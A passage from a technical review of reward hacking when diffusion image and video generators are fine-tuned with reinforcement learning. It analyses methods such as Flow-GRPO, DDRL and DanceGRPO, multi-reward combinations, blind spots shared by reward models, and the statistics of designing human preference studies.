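| GenEval: Flow-GRPO, later | 0.893 | 3.446 | 3.506 | 3.086 | 0.464 |

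For the later text-rendering version of Flow-GRPO, u is 3.295, so the corrected score is 0.954 × 0.295 + 0.2 = 0.481. The earlier version had a lower reward but a higher u of 3.400, which gives 0.548. The corrected score therefore fell while the reward rose, in agreement with the raters. (The formula gives GDRO 0.565 on text rendering instead of the published 0.570, but this doesn't change the ranking.)

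On GenEval, the coherence and style scores also fell as Flow-GRPO's reward rose. The later images look almost like flat drawings, with plain backgrounds and objects of the wrong relative size. At the same reward, both scores fell less with GDRO, and its images kept more detail.

But UnifiedReward is itself a proxy, and its scores didn't match people's judgments on the text-rendering task. It gave the earlier Flow-GRPO version a slightly higher alignment score than the base model, but raters chose that version less often on prompt match. Both Flow-GRPO versions also have higher corrected scores than the base model, even though one got only 8% of the quality votes. The corrected score includes their better spelling, so a generator can score higher than the base model and still look worse to most people.

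The constant in the formula sets how much lost quality a gain in reward can offset. If it were above about 3.09 instead of 3, the later Flow-GRPO version would rank below the base model. The team left alignment out of the GenEval formula because it rose as the images got worse, and explained that GenEval's prompts mention no details whose loss could lower it. That reason is sensible, but it required knowing beforehand which images were worse. The choice of components also affects the result, since with alignment included, Flow-GRPO's corrected score would rise slightly, from 0.507 to 0.509, instead of falling.

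Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected score follows the trend of reward hacking but doesn't measure its extent precisely. They also report that the score doesn't rise throughout GDRO training, so GDRO doesn't prevent hacking completely. With a weaker β, GDRO reached a text-rendering reward of 0.85 by step 100, but the images had stripes and were badly degraded.

### Votes on reward-trained video

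In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (2025), Ye, Zheng and colleagues collected human votes on video generators before and after reward training. They trained an early version of Cosmos2.5, NVIDIA's video model, at 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. One training reward was the average of VideoAlign's three scores. The other was the average of five VBench dimensions: subject consistency, background consistency, motion smoothness, aesthetic quality and imaging quality. Three of those five favour still videos, and none rewards movement.

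The team trained video generators on VideoAlign for 256 iterations using DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO and its own method, DDRL. Voters then compared each generator's videos with the base model's. The generators trained with DanceGRPO and with two settings of Flow-GRPO won 4% to 8% of comparisons, lost 32% to 84% and tied the rest. The 84% loss rate appears to be for Flow-GRPO with the weaker of two KL penalties. DDRL won 32%, lost 16% and tied 52%.

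These results are direct evidence of reward hacking in video, because VideoAlign's score rose while people preferred the original videos. The sample videos show excessive colour, blur, grid patterns and ignored instructions. The evidence that DDRL improves on the base model is weaker here. All the percentages are even whole numbers, as they would be with 50 votes per comparison. If there were 50 votes, DDRL won 16 and lost 8, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 15% of the time.

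For the main comparison, Ye and colleagues stopped training after 128 iterations and used a running average of the weights to limit the damage from the existing methods. Voters compared DDRL with each alternative on videos made from text alone and from text plus a starting image, casting about 9,600 votes in all. The table shows DDRL's share of wins minus the alternative's, in percentage points.

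| Model size | Training reward | Input | Lead over base model | Lead over DanceGRPO | Lead over Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | VideoAlign | Text | 22.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| 2B | VideoAlign | Text and image | 4.2 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| 2B | VBench | Text | 8.9 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 2B | VBench | Text and image | 15.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| 14B | VideoAlign | Text | 8.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 14B | VideoAlign | Text and image | 12.5 | 5.9 | 11.6 |
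| 14B | VBench | Text | 4.5 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| 14B | VBench | Text and image | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

If the votes were spread evenly, each lead is based on about 400 votes. With half of them ties, the margin of error is about 7 points, so several of the smaller leads could be due to chance. All 24 leads are in the same direction, which is more persuasive, although the three comparisons in each row use the same DDRL generator.

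DDRL's lead over DanceGRPO was smaller than its lead over the base model in seven of the eight settings. People may therefore have liked DanceGRPO's videos better than the base model's after 128 iterations, though no direct vote confirms this. If so, DanceGRPO first improved the videos, then made them worse than the base model's by iteration 256. That would fit the rise and fall in quality that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in language models.

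With the 2B model, text input and the VideoAlign reward, DanceGRPO had the highest average reward at 0.715, compared with 0.604 for DDRL and 0.408 for the base model. DanceGRPO's gains came from visual and motion quality, while its text alignment fell from 1.69 to 1.50; DDRL raised all three scores.

The voting was double-blind, and the videos appeared in random order. But only fifteen people voted, and half were authors, who may have recognised each method's typical look. The test prompts came from the same distribution as the training data. Voters gave only one overall preference per pair, so the votes don't show whether motion improved.

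### A penalty measured on data

DDRL differs from Flow-GRPO mainly in where it measures the KL penalty. Flow-GRPO compares the trained and base models on noisy samples from the trained generator, so its penalty is unreliable where the base model covers those samples poorly. In one run with a strong penalty (β = 0.1), noise textures appeared in the videos even though the measured KL divergence stayed stable.

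DDRL uses the divergence in the other direction, from the data to the generator. In practice, this means adding ordinary diffusion training to the reward update:

loss = ‖predicted noise − true noise‖² − A · log p(denoising step)

The first term uses videos from a dataset, and the second uses generated videos. A is the GRPO advantage divided by β. Ye and colleagues prove that their full objective has the familiar closed form, with the data distribution in place of the base model's. The practical loss simplifies that objective, so the proof doesn't cover it exactly.

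Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, the data term also acts on kinds of video that the generator has almost stopped making. But it is lenient towards new kinds of output. If a generator devotes a share s of its output to exploits that never occur in the data, and otherwise matches the data, the divergence is

KL(data ‖ p) = −log(1 − s).

At s = 10% this is only 0.105, no matter how strange the exploits look. A data penalty therefore slows exploitation but does not rule it out. In the CoRe experiment, Wan2.1 lost more than half of its motion despite a similar data anchor.

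DDRL can also use images from the base model as its data. Ye and colleagues tested this by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text rendering and comparing versions with similar text accuracy.

| Method | Text accuracy | Lead of DDRL in votes | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.566 | – | 0.321 | 1.13 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 53.0 | 0.309 | 0.80 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | 22.1 | 0.313 | 1.03 |
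| DDRL | 0.823 | 0 | 0.320 | 1.14 |

Here PickScore, the held-out scores and the voters all ranked the three trained generators in the same order. Held-out scores can therefore help researchers choose which versions to show to people, even when the scores can't replace the vote. Ye and colleagues suggest that measuring the rise in a trained generator's diffusion loss is another check that takes little compute. When the loss had risen by more than 10%, the generator's outputs were mostly hacked.

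### Designing a human comparison

In a useful study, people who did not develop the method compare pairs of outputs made from the same prompt, one from the base model and one from the trained generator, with the names hidden and the sides chosen at random. *GenOlympiad* (2026), an image benchmark, checked its automatic judge against 41 paid annotators, who saw neither the generators' names nor the judge's answers. Three people answered each question, and the majority decided.

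Asking raters about each quality separately prevents a gain in one from hiding a loss in another. Kamath and colleagues needed only ratings of prompt match, but they also asked about image quality because this helped annotators keep the two apart. For video, raters should also judge whether the motion looks natural and whether there is as much as the prompt requires. To detect a loss of variety, they need to see several outputs from each generator for the same prompt. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, image quality held up, but the generator produced nearly identical pictures from different starting noise.

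The prompts should differ from the training prompts in type as well as wording. GenEval's prompts name a few objects and nothing else, so a picture that has lost its background still matches them. Prompts that describe a setting, a style and an action would reveal that loss.

The number of votes determines how small a preference the study can detect. If a share p of n independent votes favours the trained generator, the 95% margin of error is approximately

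1.96 · √(p · (1 − p) / n).

Near an even split, the 95% margin of error is 9.8 percentage points for 100 votes and 3.1 points for 1,000. With 100 votes, a 55% preference can't be distinguished from no preference, and the 61% for text match in VADER's human study was only just distinguishable. A study needs roughly 800 votes for an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55%.

Votes on the same pair aren't independent, because one badly drawn hand can influence everyone who sees it. If m people judge each pair and their votes have a correlation c, then n votes are worth only about

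n / (1 + (m − 1) · c)

independent ones. The table shows the margin of error near an even split, with c = 0.2 as an assumed value.

| Total votes | One vote per pair | 20 votes per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±21.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±6.8 points |

With the same correlation, the 420 votes on each question about FLUX.1 give about as much information as 84 independent votes. The base model's 15-point lead over the earlier Flow-GRPO version on quality is then about two standard errors, rather than the 4.5 it would be if all the votes were independent. Its 25-point lead over the later version is still well beyond what chance would explain. With a fixed number of votes, a developer usually learns more by using more prompts than by having more raters judge each pair.

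## Training on several rewards, or on a better reward model

A developer who finds that a generator has exploited its training reward usually changes the reward. The LongCat-Video team added a motion reward when training on HPSv3 made the model's videos static, and other teams have tried to build reward models that are harder to exploit. An added reward can prevent a particular kind of damage only if it penalises that damage. Researchers often evaluate a combination of rewards on the same scores they trained on, and higher scores are then weak evidence that the outputs improved.

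### Rewards on different scales

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

R = w₁ · r₁ + w₂ · r₂ + …

GRPO trains on differences between outputs in a group, so a reward's influence depends on its weight times its standard deviation within the group. As an invented example, suppose a generator makes four videos for one prompt. Each video gets a PickScore and a motion reward from 0 to 1, and both rewards have a weight of 1.

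| Video | PickScore | Motion reward | Advantage from the sum | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22.0 | 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.04 |
| B | 21.4 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| C | 21.0 | 0.3 | −0.32 | 0.93 |
| D | 20.6 | 0.2 | −1.38 | −1.26 |

The sum ranks the videos in the same order as PickScore, because PickScore's standard deviation is about seven times as large. Training would reinforce A, the video with the least motion. If the developer converts each reward to an advantage before adding them, C ranks first and A is average.

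Xue and colleagues add separate advantages in DanceGRPO for this reason, and the *LongCat-Video Technical Report* uses a weighted sum of separate advantages. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) instead adds VideoAlign's three weighted scores before normalising the total, so its weights also have to compensate for any differences in the scores' spread.

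Normalising each reward makes differences too small for any viewer to notice count as much as large ones. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) avoids this by converting scores to win rates, the probability that one image beats another. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a PickScore lead of 0.01 to a win rate of 50.25%, barely above chance.

### The Pareto front

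One video dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of videos that no other video dominates. In the example, A, B and C form the front, and B dominates D. A generator that makes videos like D can improve on both rewards at once, but moving along the front always raises one reward and lowers the other.

The weights determine which part of the front training moves the model towards. If PickScore has a weight of 1, A has the highest weighted sum when the motion weight is below 5, and C has the highest when it is above 5. No motion weight puts B first, though many viewers might prefer its compromise. A small change in a weight can therefore shift training from one extreme to the other, although a KL penalty makes the shift more gradual.

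The covariance identity gives the effect of a weighted sum on any other property S:

dE[S]/dλ = w₁ · Cov(r₁, S) + w₂ · Cov(r₂, S)

If the generator makes the four videos equally often, PickScore and the motion reward have a covariance of −0.025, and the motion reward has a variance of 0.005. With equal weights, the motion score therefore falls at a rate of 0.02, even though it is part of the training reward. The motion score rises only when its weight is more than five times the PickScore weight. This is one way that a component of the reward can fall while the total rises, as the ViCLIP score did on VideoCrafter2.

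### HPS with CLIP, and GenEval with HPS

Xue and colleagues trained two image generators on HPSv2.1 alone and on HPSv2.1 plus CLIP's score for prompt match. They held out PickScore and GenEval in every run. The table shows PickScore multiplied by 100 to match the usual scale.

| Generator and training reward | HPSv2.1 | CLIP | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (base model) | 0.239 | 0.363 | 20.2 | 0.421 |
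| HPSv2.1 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 21.7 | 0.521 |
| HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.335 | 0.395 | 21.5 | 0.522 |
| FLUX.1-dev (base model) | 0.304 | 0.405 | 22.4 | 0.659 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 23.0 | 0.561 |
| HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 22.8 | 0.687 |

On FLUX.1-dev, training on HPSv2.1 alone lowered GenEval by 0.098. That drop would be more than three standard errors even with only one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts. Adding CLIP as a second reward raised GenEval slightly above the base model's score but lost a little over two fifths of the HPSv2.1 gain. PickScore rose in both runs, but it rose more with HPSv2.1 alone, so a developer who relied on it would have chosen the generator that followed prompts less well.

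Training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2.1 alone raised every score, and adding CLIP as a reward barely changed the GenEval score. The contrast resembles the one between the two sizes of Janus-Pro, where HPS training helped the weaker generator and made the stronger one's images less realistic. It gives some further support to the idea that a preference reward does more harm to a generator that is already good. However, GenEval isn't fully independent of the CLIP reward, because it uses CLIP to identify colours.

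Xue and colleagues also describe the images from HPSv2.1 training as "oily" and those from the combination as more natural, and show examples. Artists preferred the trained generators' outputs in a test with 240 prompts for FLUX.1, but Xue and colleagues don't report a vote comparing HPSv2.1 alone with the combination.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* added HPSv2.1 to GenEval, a different kind of reward. Generators trained on GenEval alone often drew the requested objects with little or no background. Training on both rewards kept the objects and produced richer scenes, though the evidence is a set of sample images. The paper states that adding the second reward delays hacking and makes it milder but does not eliminate it, and it recommends stopping training early.

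Its numerical comparison covers three rewards: CLIP, HPSv2.1 and GenEval. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.924 on GenEval after training on all three, and 0.976 after training on GenEval alone. Its HPSv2.1 score was 0.313 after training on all three, and 0.364 after training on HPSv2.1 alone. In the joint training, each reward applied to a different third of the prompts, so the lower scores may partly reflect less training on each reward. All three measures were training rewards, so the comparison has no held-out score. The base model generated images without guidance and scored 0.20 on GenEval, while Flow-GRPO reported 0.63 for the same model. Part of the gain from training may therefore only restore what guidance normally provides.

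This method uses a value network to predict the final reward from a noisy latent, and how it combines rewards with separate scales also matters. Giving the network a separate output for each of the three rewards, instead of one output for all of them, raised GenEval from 0.424 to 0.499 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and also raised the other two rewards.

### Combined rewards for video

The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* describes three rewards. HPSv3 scores visual quality, and two models based on VideoAlign and fine-tuned on the team's own annotations score motion and text alignment. The team combines them so that each can counteract the exploitation of another while still contributing its own gains. *KVPO* (2026) also aims to reduce reward hacking by scoring the same three criteria, using HPSv3 and the official VideoAlign scores. For long videos, it scores each segment separately and averages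 the scores, so an abrupt change between segments may not lower the reward.

A reward for motion quality doesn't necessarily increase the amount of motion. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) reports that dynamic degree, which measures only the amount of movement, fell when the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 was trained on VideoReward, the model that produces VideoAlign's scores. This is probably because clips with less movement have fewer chances to show motion errors. Training on the paper's own reward model, UnifiedReward-Flex, which adapts its criteria to each prompt, raised dynamic degree from 58.6% to 70.8%. Both percentages match whole numbers of videos out of 360. If that was the sample size, the gain is more than three standard errors. Dynamic degree was not part of the reward, but its increase doesn't establish that the movement looked better.

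Xue and colleagues also used VideoAlign to train the video generator HunyuanVideo, but left out its text-alignment score because it was unstable. Visual quality rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and motion quality from 1.37 to 3.85. HunyuanVideo was trained on both scores, so these gains don't rule out hacking. Including text alignment in the reward might not have kept that score from falling. When Ye and colleagues used DanceGRPO to train Cosmos2.5 on all three VideoAlign scores, text alignment still fell.

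Fixed weights can also become unsuitable during training. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) reports that VideoAlign's scores saturate late in training. When all the videos in a group score close to the maximum, the differences between their scores are mostly noise, which GRPO's normalisation amplifies. The paper reports that this produces wrong updates and eventually makes training collapse.

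Larger reward models delayed saturation but didn't prevent it. The paper's method, TaRoS, reduces the weight of saturated components. With it, the reward grew more steadily and for longer, but this does not rule out reward hacking. The sample videos have more vivid colours, which the paper describes as an improvement, but excessive colour was a common fault in generators trained on HPSv2 and VideoAlign. Human votes on videos from late in training would help show whether the colours are an improvement or a sign of reward hacking.

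### Three kinds of question in Diffusion-DRF

*Diffusion-DRF* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding rewards one kind at a time when training a video generator, the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1. The rewards came from a frozen vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered questions about the generated videos. An automatic procedure turned each caption into questions about text alignment, physics and visual quality. For physics and visual quality, Qwen was also given a real video with the same caption.

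Each question has a reference answer, which consists of "yes" or "no" and a short explanation. The reward is the total log-probability that the vision-language model gives to the words of these answers:

R = Σ log p(word | video, question, earlier words)

Training passes the gradient of this reward back through the decoder and the last few denoising steps, much as VADER does. The team then scored the generators on VBench-2.0, whose total score is the average of five category scores.

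| Questions used in training | Creativity | Commonsense | Controllability | Human fidelity | Physics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 53.79 | 55.52 | 26.59 | 80.65 | 48.40 | 52.99 |
| Alignment | 49.41 | 53.80 | 27.03 | 74.88 | 55.64 | 52.15 |
| Alignment + physics | 50.56 | 60.12 | 25.72 | 75.57 | 55.78 | 53.55 |
| Alignment + visual quality | 52.34 | 55.81 | 27.80 | 79.02 | 54.65 | 53.92 |
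| All three | 54.58 | 56.96 | 27.98 | 80.51 | 56.85 | 55.38 |

Training on alignment questions alone lowered the total score by 0.84, mainly because human fidelity and creativity fell. Adding visual-quality questions recovered most of both losses. With all three kinds of question, the total was 2.39 above the base model's. This fits the idea that a second reward helps when it covers something that training on the first one damages.

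The physics scores complicate the explanation. Alignment questions alone raised the physics score by 7.24 points, and adding physics questions raised it by only 0.14 more. The physics questions mainly raised the commonsense score, by 6.3 points. In a wider comparison by Wang and colleagues, every training method raised the VBench-2.0 score for materials by at least 29 points, including PickScore training, which uses no physics questions. The base model may have had an unusually low physics score in this evaluation. In the CoRe experiments, the same size of Wan2.1 scored 60.0 on physics before reward training.

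On the four categories other than physics, the base model averages 54.1. Only the generator trained on all three kinds of question scores higher, at 55.0. The one trained on alignment and visual quality averages 53.7, and the one trained on alignment and physics averages 53.0. Each result seems to come from one training run, so the 0.9-point gain could easily be chance.

One row of the published ablation is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues tested a version with yes-or-no questions and no explanations, and its scores match the alignment-plus-physics row to two decimal places in all five categories and the total. This is probably a copying error. If so, at least one of the two results is unknown, and the table can't support the claim that explanations raise the total from 53.55 to 55.38. Longer explanations gave a total of 54.25, lower than the standard ones, although Wang and colleagues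 describe them as a further improvement.

The comparison over a long training run is better evidence of reduced hacking. The generator trained on PickScore soon fell below the base model's VBench-2.0 total. Even its best saved version scored 49.62, and its creativity score had dropped by a third, from 53.79 to 35.97. Training on VideoAlign, or on a single yes-or-no question about whether the video matched the prompt, first raised the total and then lowered it. Only the generator trained on all three kinds of question stayed above the base model's total throughout.

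The single-question result also weakens Wang and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning a vision-language model to predict preferences makes it easier to exploit because it loses some of its general understanding of video. The model that answered the single question was frozen, so it had lost none of that understanding, but the generator still deteriorated.

People compared the finished method with the base model on 200 prompts. On text alignment, the finished method won 29% of comparisons, tied 54% and lost 17%. If the judgements were independent, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. This is evidence that the method improves text alignment, but the judges did not rate motion or visual quality, or see the versions trained on fewer kinds of question.

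### Rewards with the same blind spot

Adding a reward can't reduce a fault that the new reward doesn't detect. By the covariance identity, the share of outputs with a fault such as an extra limb changes at a rate equal to the weighted sum of the two rewards' covariances with that fault. If both covariances are zero, the rate is zero whatever the weights. HPS and DeQA did no better than chance on Hong and colleagues' artifact pairs, so training on both would probably do little to reduce extra limbs.

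Averaging many similar reward models reduces their separate errors but leaves the shared one. Suppose that each score is q + c + eₖ, where q is real quality, c an error common to all the models and eₖ the error of model k, and that all these parts are independent with equal variance. The correlation between quality and the average of K scores is then

1 / √(2 + 1/K).

It is 0.58 for one model, 0.63 for two and 0.69 for ten, and adding more models cannot raise it above 0.71. *Helping or Herding?* found this kind of shared error in ensembles of language reward models.

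Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, found a blind spot common to several image reward models. They gave each model one image with two descriptions, only one of them correct, and counted how often the correct description scored higher (random guessing gives 50%). The image's attractiveness can't affect the result, because both descriptions go with the same image.

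| Model | Who does what to whom (Winoground) | Spatial relations (CVBench) | Position (WhatsUp) | Counting (CVBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.4% | 53.5% | 48.9% | 57.8% |
| ImageReward | 56.8% | 51.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| PickScore | 54.6% | 51.7% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| HPSv2 | 54.2% | 48.9% | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| HPSv3 | 66.9% | 79.1% | 85.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.4% | 89.2% | 97.0% | 70.5% |

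A developer who trains on PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward together would therefore have three rewards that barely depend on whether a cup is to the left or right of a plate. HPSv2 would also be a poor held-out check on object positions for a model trained on PickScore.

However, the test may understate what these reward models contribute to training. Preference training compares images made from the same prompt, so it doesn't determine whether a model gives higher scores to one prompt than to another. A model could rank images correctly for each prompt and still fail this test because it scores every image higher with the wrong description. But this can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP's pretraining does compare several captions for the same image, and CLIP is no better than the others at spatial relations.

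### Strong and weak rewards

Ba, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) that some rewards do more harm than good when combined with others. They classify rewards as weak or strong by how accurately each predicts human choices between images. CLIP (60%) and HPS (73%) count as weak, while ICT (88%) and HP (88%) count as strong. The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because ICT and one of the two test datasets come from the team's earlier work.

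Training on CLIP alone, a weak reward, lowered the score on one of the two strong rewards. After 200 steps, CLIP had risen by 3.4%, and HPS and HP had hardly changed. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.3%, but HPS was down 2.8% and HP was down 4.4%. ICT was up 6.2%, so the two strong rewards moved in opposite directions. A developer who stopped checking held-out scores at step 200 would have missed nearly all of the drop in HPS and HP.

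Ba and colleagues also blame training towards one global target. Their formula for the usual loss is

L = C − Σ wₖ · rₖ,

where C is the same for all prompts, although the best reward a generator can honestly reach differs from prompt to prompt. But C disappears when one differentiates the loss, so its value can't affect training in this form. The real difficulty is that nothing in the loss stops pushing once an image is as good as its prompt allows. The relative target in CoRe addresses the same problem.

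Their remedy first generates 50 images per prompt and finds the Pareto front among them. Training then moves the scores of dominated images towards that front using optimal transport, which here matches dominated images to images on the front so that the total squared distance between their scores is as small as possible. GPT-4o regularly checks the generated images for signs of collapse. When it finds any, the procedure removes the weak reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. In the main experiment, which trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, only the ICT and HP rewards remained after these removals. From then on, training used the best images in each new batch as targets.

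The team measured how often an image from the trained generator beat the base model's image on all four rewards, and how often it lost on all four. If training had no effect and the rewards were independent, each would happen about 6% of the time.

| Version of the method | Better on all four rewards | Worse on all four rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fronts, all four rewards | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Fixed fronts, weak rewards removed | 14.9% | 4.3% |
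| Full method | 17.1% | 2.4% |

Removing CLIP and HPS from training doubled the share of images that improved on all four rewards, including those two. This is good evidence that training on more rewards isn't always better. Average scores would hide some of the remaining losses. With the full method, the mean CLIP score rose from 0.337 to 0.353, but the CLIP score was higher than the base model's on only 44% of prompts.

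The held-out scores changed little. PickScore rose from 22.74 to 22.82, which corresponds to a 52% chance of a person preferring the new image, and the aesthetic score rose from 6.28 to 6.36. But in a study using prompts from DiffusionDB, ten annotators preferred the new images to the base model's 76% of the time, to those from an ordinary weighted sum of the four rewards 80% of the time, and to those from training on HP alone 61% of the time.

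The study used 300 prompts, but all seven published win rates match whole numbers of votes out of 93. If those were 93 independent votes, the 95% interval for the comparison with HP alone runs from about 51% to 71%. The new images' smaller lead over HP training suggests that much of the benefit came from choosing a reward that predicts human preference well, and less from how the rewards were combined. A test of combined rewards should therefore include training on a single strong reward for comparison.

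### Better reward models

A more accurate reward model can lose other abilities while it learns to predict preferences. Su and colleagues found that HPSv3, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was 10 points more accurate than the original model on ImageReward's preference test, but its accuracy on Winoground fell from 83.4% to 66.9%. Training fewer weights, or averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, did little to prevent such losses. Fine-tuning the model's probability of answering "yes" preserved more of its visual understanding but made it about two points less accurate at predicting preferences than a model with a separate score output.

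Su and colleagues trace the problem to the preference data. Divide a reward into a part a(x) that depends only on the image and a part m(x, c) that depends on the match between image and prompt. For an ordinary pair with one prompt, the difference in reward is

[a(winner) − a(loser)] + [m(winner, c) − m(loser, c)].

A reward model can fit many such pairs by learning only which image looks better. Their CrossPairs data therefore pairs one image x with a correct and an incorrect description. The image part cancels, which leaves

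m(x, correct) − m(x, incorrect).

They made 37,444 such pairs from existing visual-reasoning datasets, for example by changing a count by one or replacing "left" with "right", and mixed them with 119,765 ordinary preference pairs. The resulting 2-billion-parameter reward model predicted 66.3% of choices on ImageReward's test, close to HPSv3's 66.8%, and had much better visual understanding than the other preference-trained models.

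The team then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and another generator, SANA, on several rewards and tested them on GenEval, which was not part of any reward. Their reward model gave the highest GenEval scores throughout, by an average of 5.5%. It also gave the best results when used only to select the best of 50 images, with 78.1% on FLUX.1-schnell compared with 75.7% for the next-best reward model. Selection doesn't change the generator, so this suggests that their reward model is better at recognising correct images.

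Su and colleagues also compared aesthetic scores and concluded that adding CrossPairs to the reward model's training data preserved aesthetic quality, compared with training on the same preferences alone. This check is useful because the new data concerns only prompt match. However, the main results include no human comparison of the trained generators, and training lasted only 50 iterations, so they provide little evidence about hacking over a long run. The trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 61.5% on GenEval, slightly below the 63% that Flow-GRPO reported before any reward training, presumably with different sampling settings. The experiments cover only images. In video, a reward model that counts objects correctly in every frame can still favour a static clip.

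*SoliReward* (2025) aims to make video reward models less sensitive to annotation noise and less susceptible to hacking. These are separate problems. Suppose annotators pick the wrong video at random in 20% of pairs. A video that people truly prefer 90% of the time then wins 74% of the recorded choices, and the Bradley-Terry score difference shrinks from 2.2 to 1.05, but the better video still scores higher. If annotators instead tend to overlook faults in videos with vivid colours, the reward model learns a consistent error that a generator can exploit. Higher accuracy on clean test labels would show progress on noise. Testing for hacking requires training a generator on the reward model and having people compare its videos with the base generator's.

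*HPSv3++*, from June 2026, addresses the drift of a generator's outputs during training by conditioning the reward model on how capable the generator is and how far training has progressed. CoRe instead refits the reward model during training. Conditioning can help only if the reward model has already learned from outputs like those that appear late in training, and a new generator may find exploits that earlier ones did not. A convincing test would therefore use a generator whose outputs were not in the reward model's training data, and have people judge the outputs it produces late in training.

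The SRPO paper, published in September 2025, claims that its image fine-tuning method avoids reward hacking with three different CLIP-based rewards. Success with three rewards is more persuasive than success with one, but CLIP-based reward models share many weaknesses. PickScore, HPSv2 and plain CLIP all perform close to chance on spatial relations, so a generator could put objects in the wrong places without lowering any of the three scores. Detecting this requires human judges or a held-out test that locates the objects, such as GenEval.
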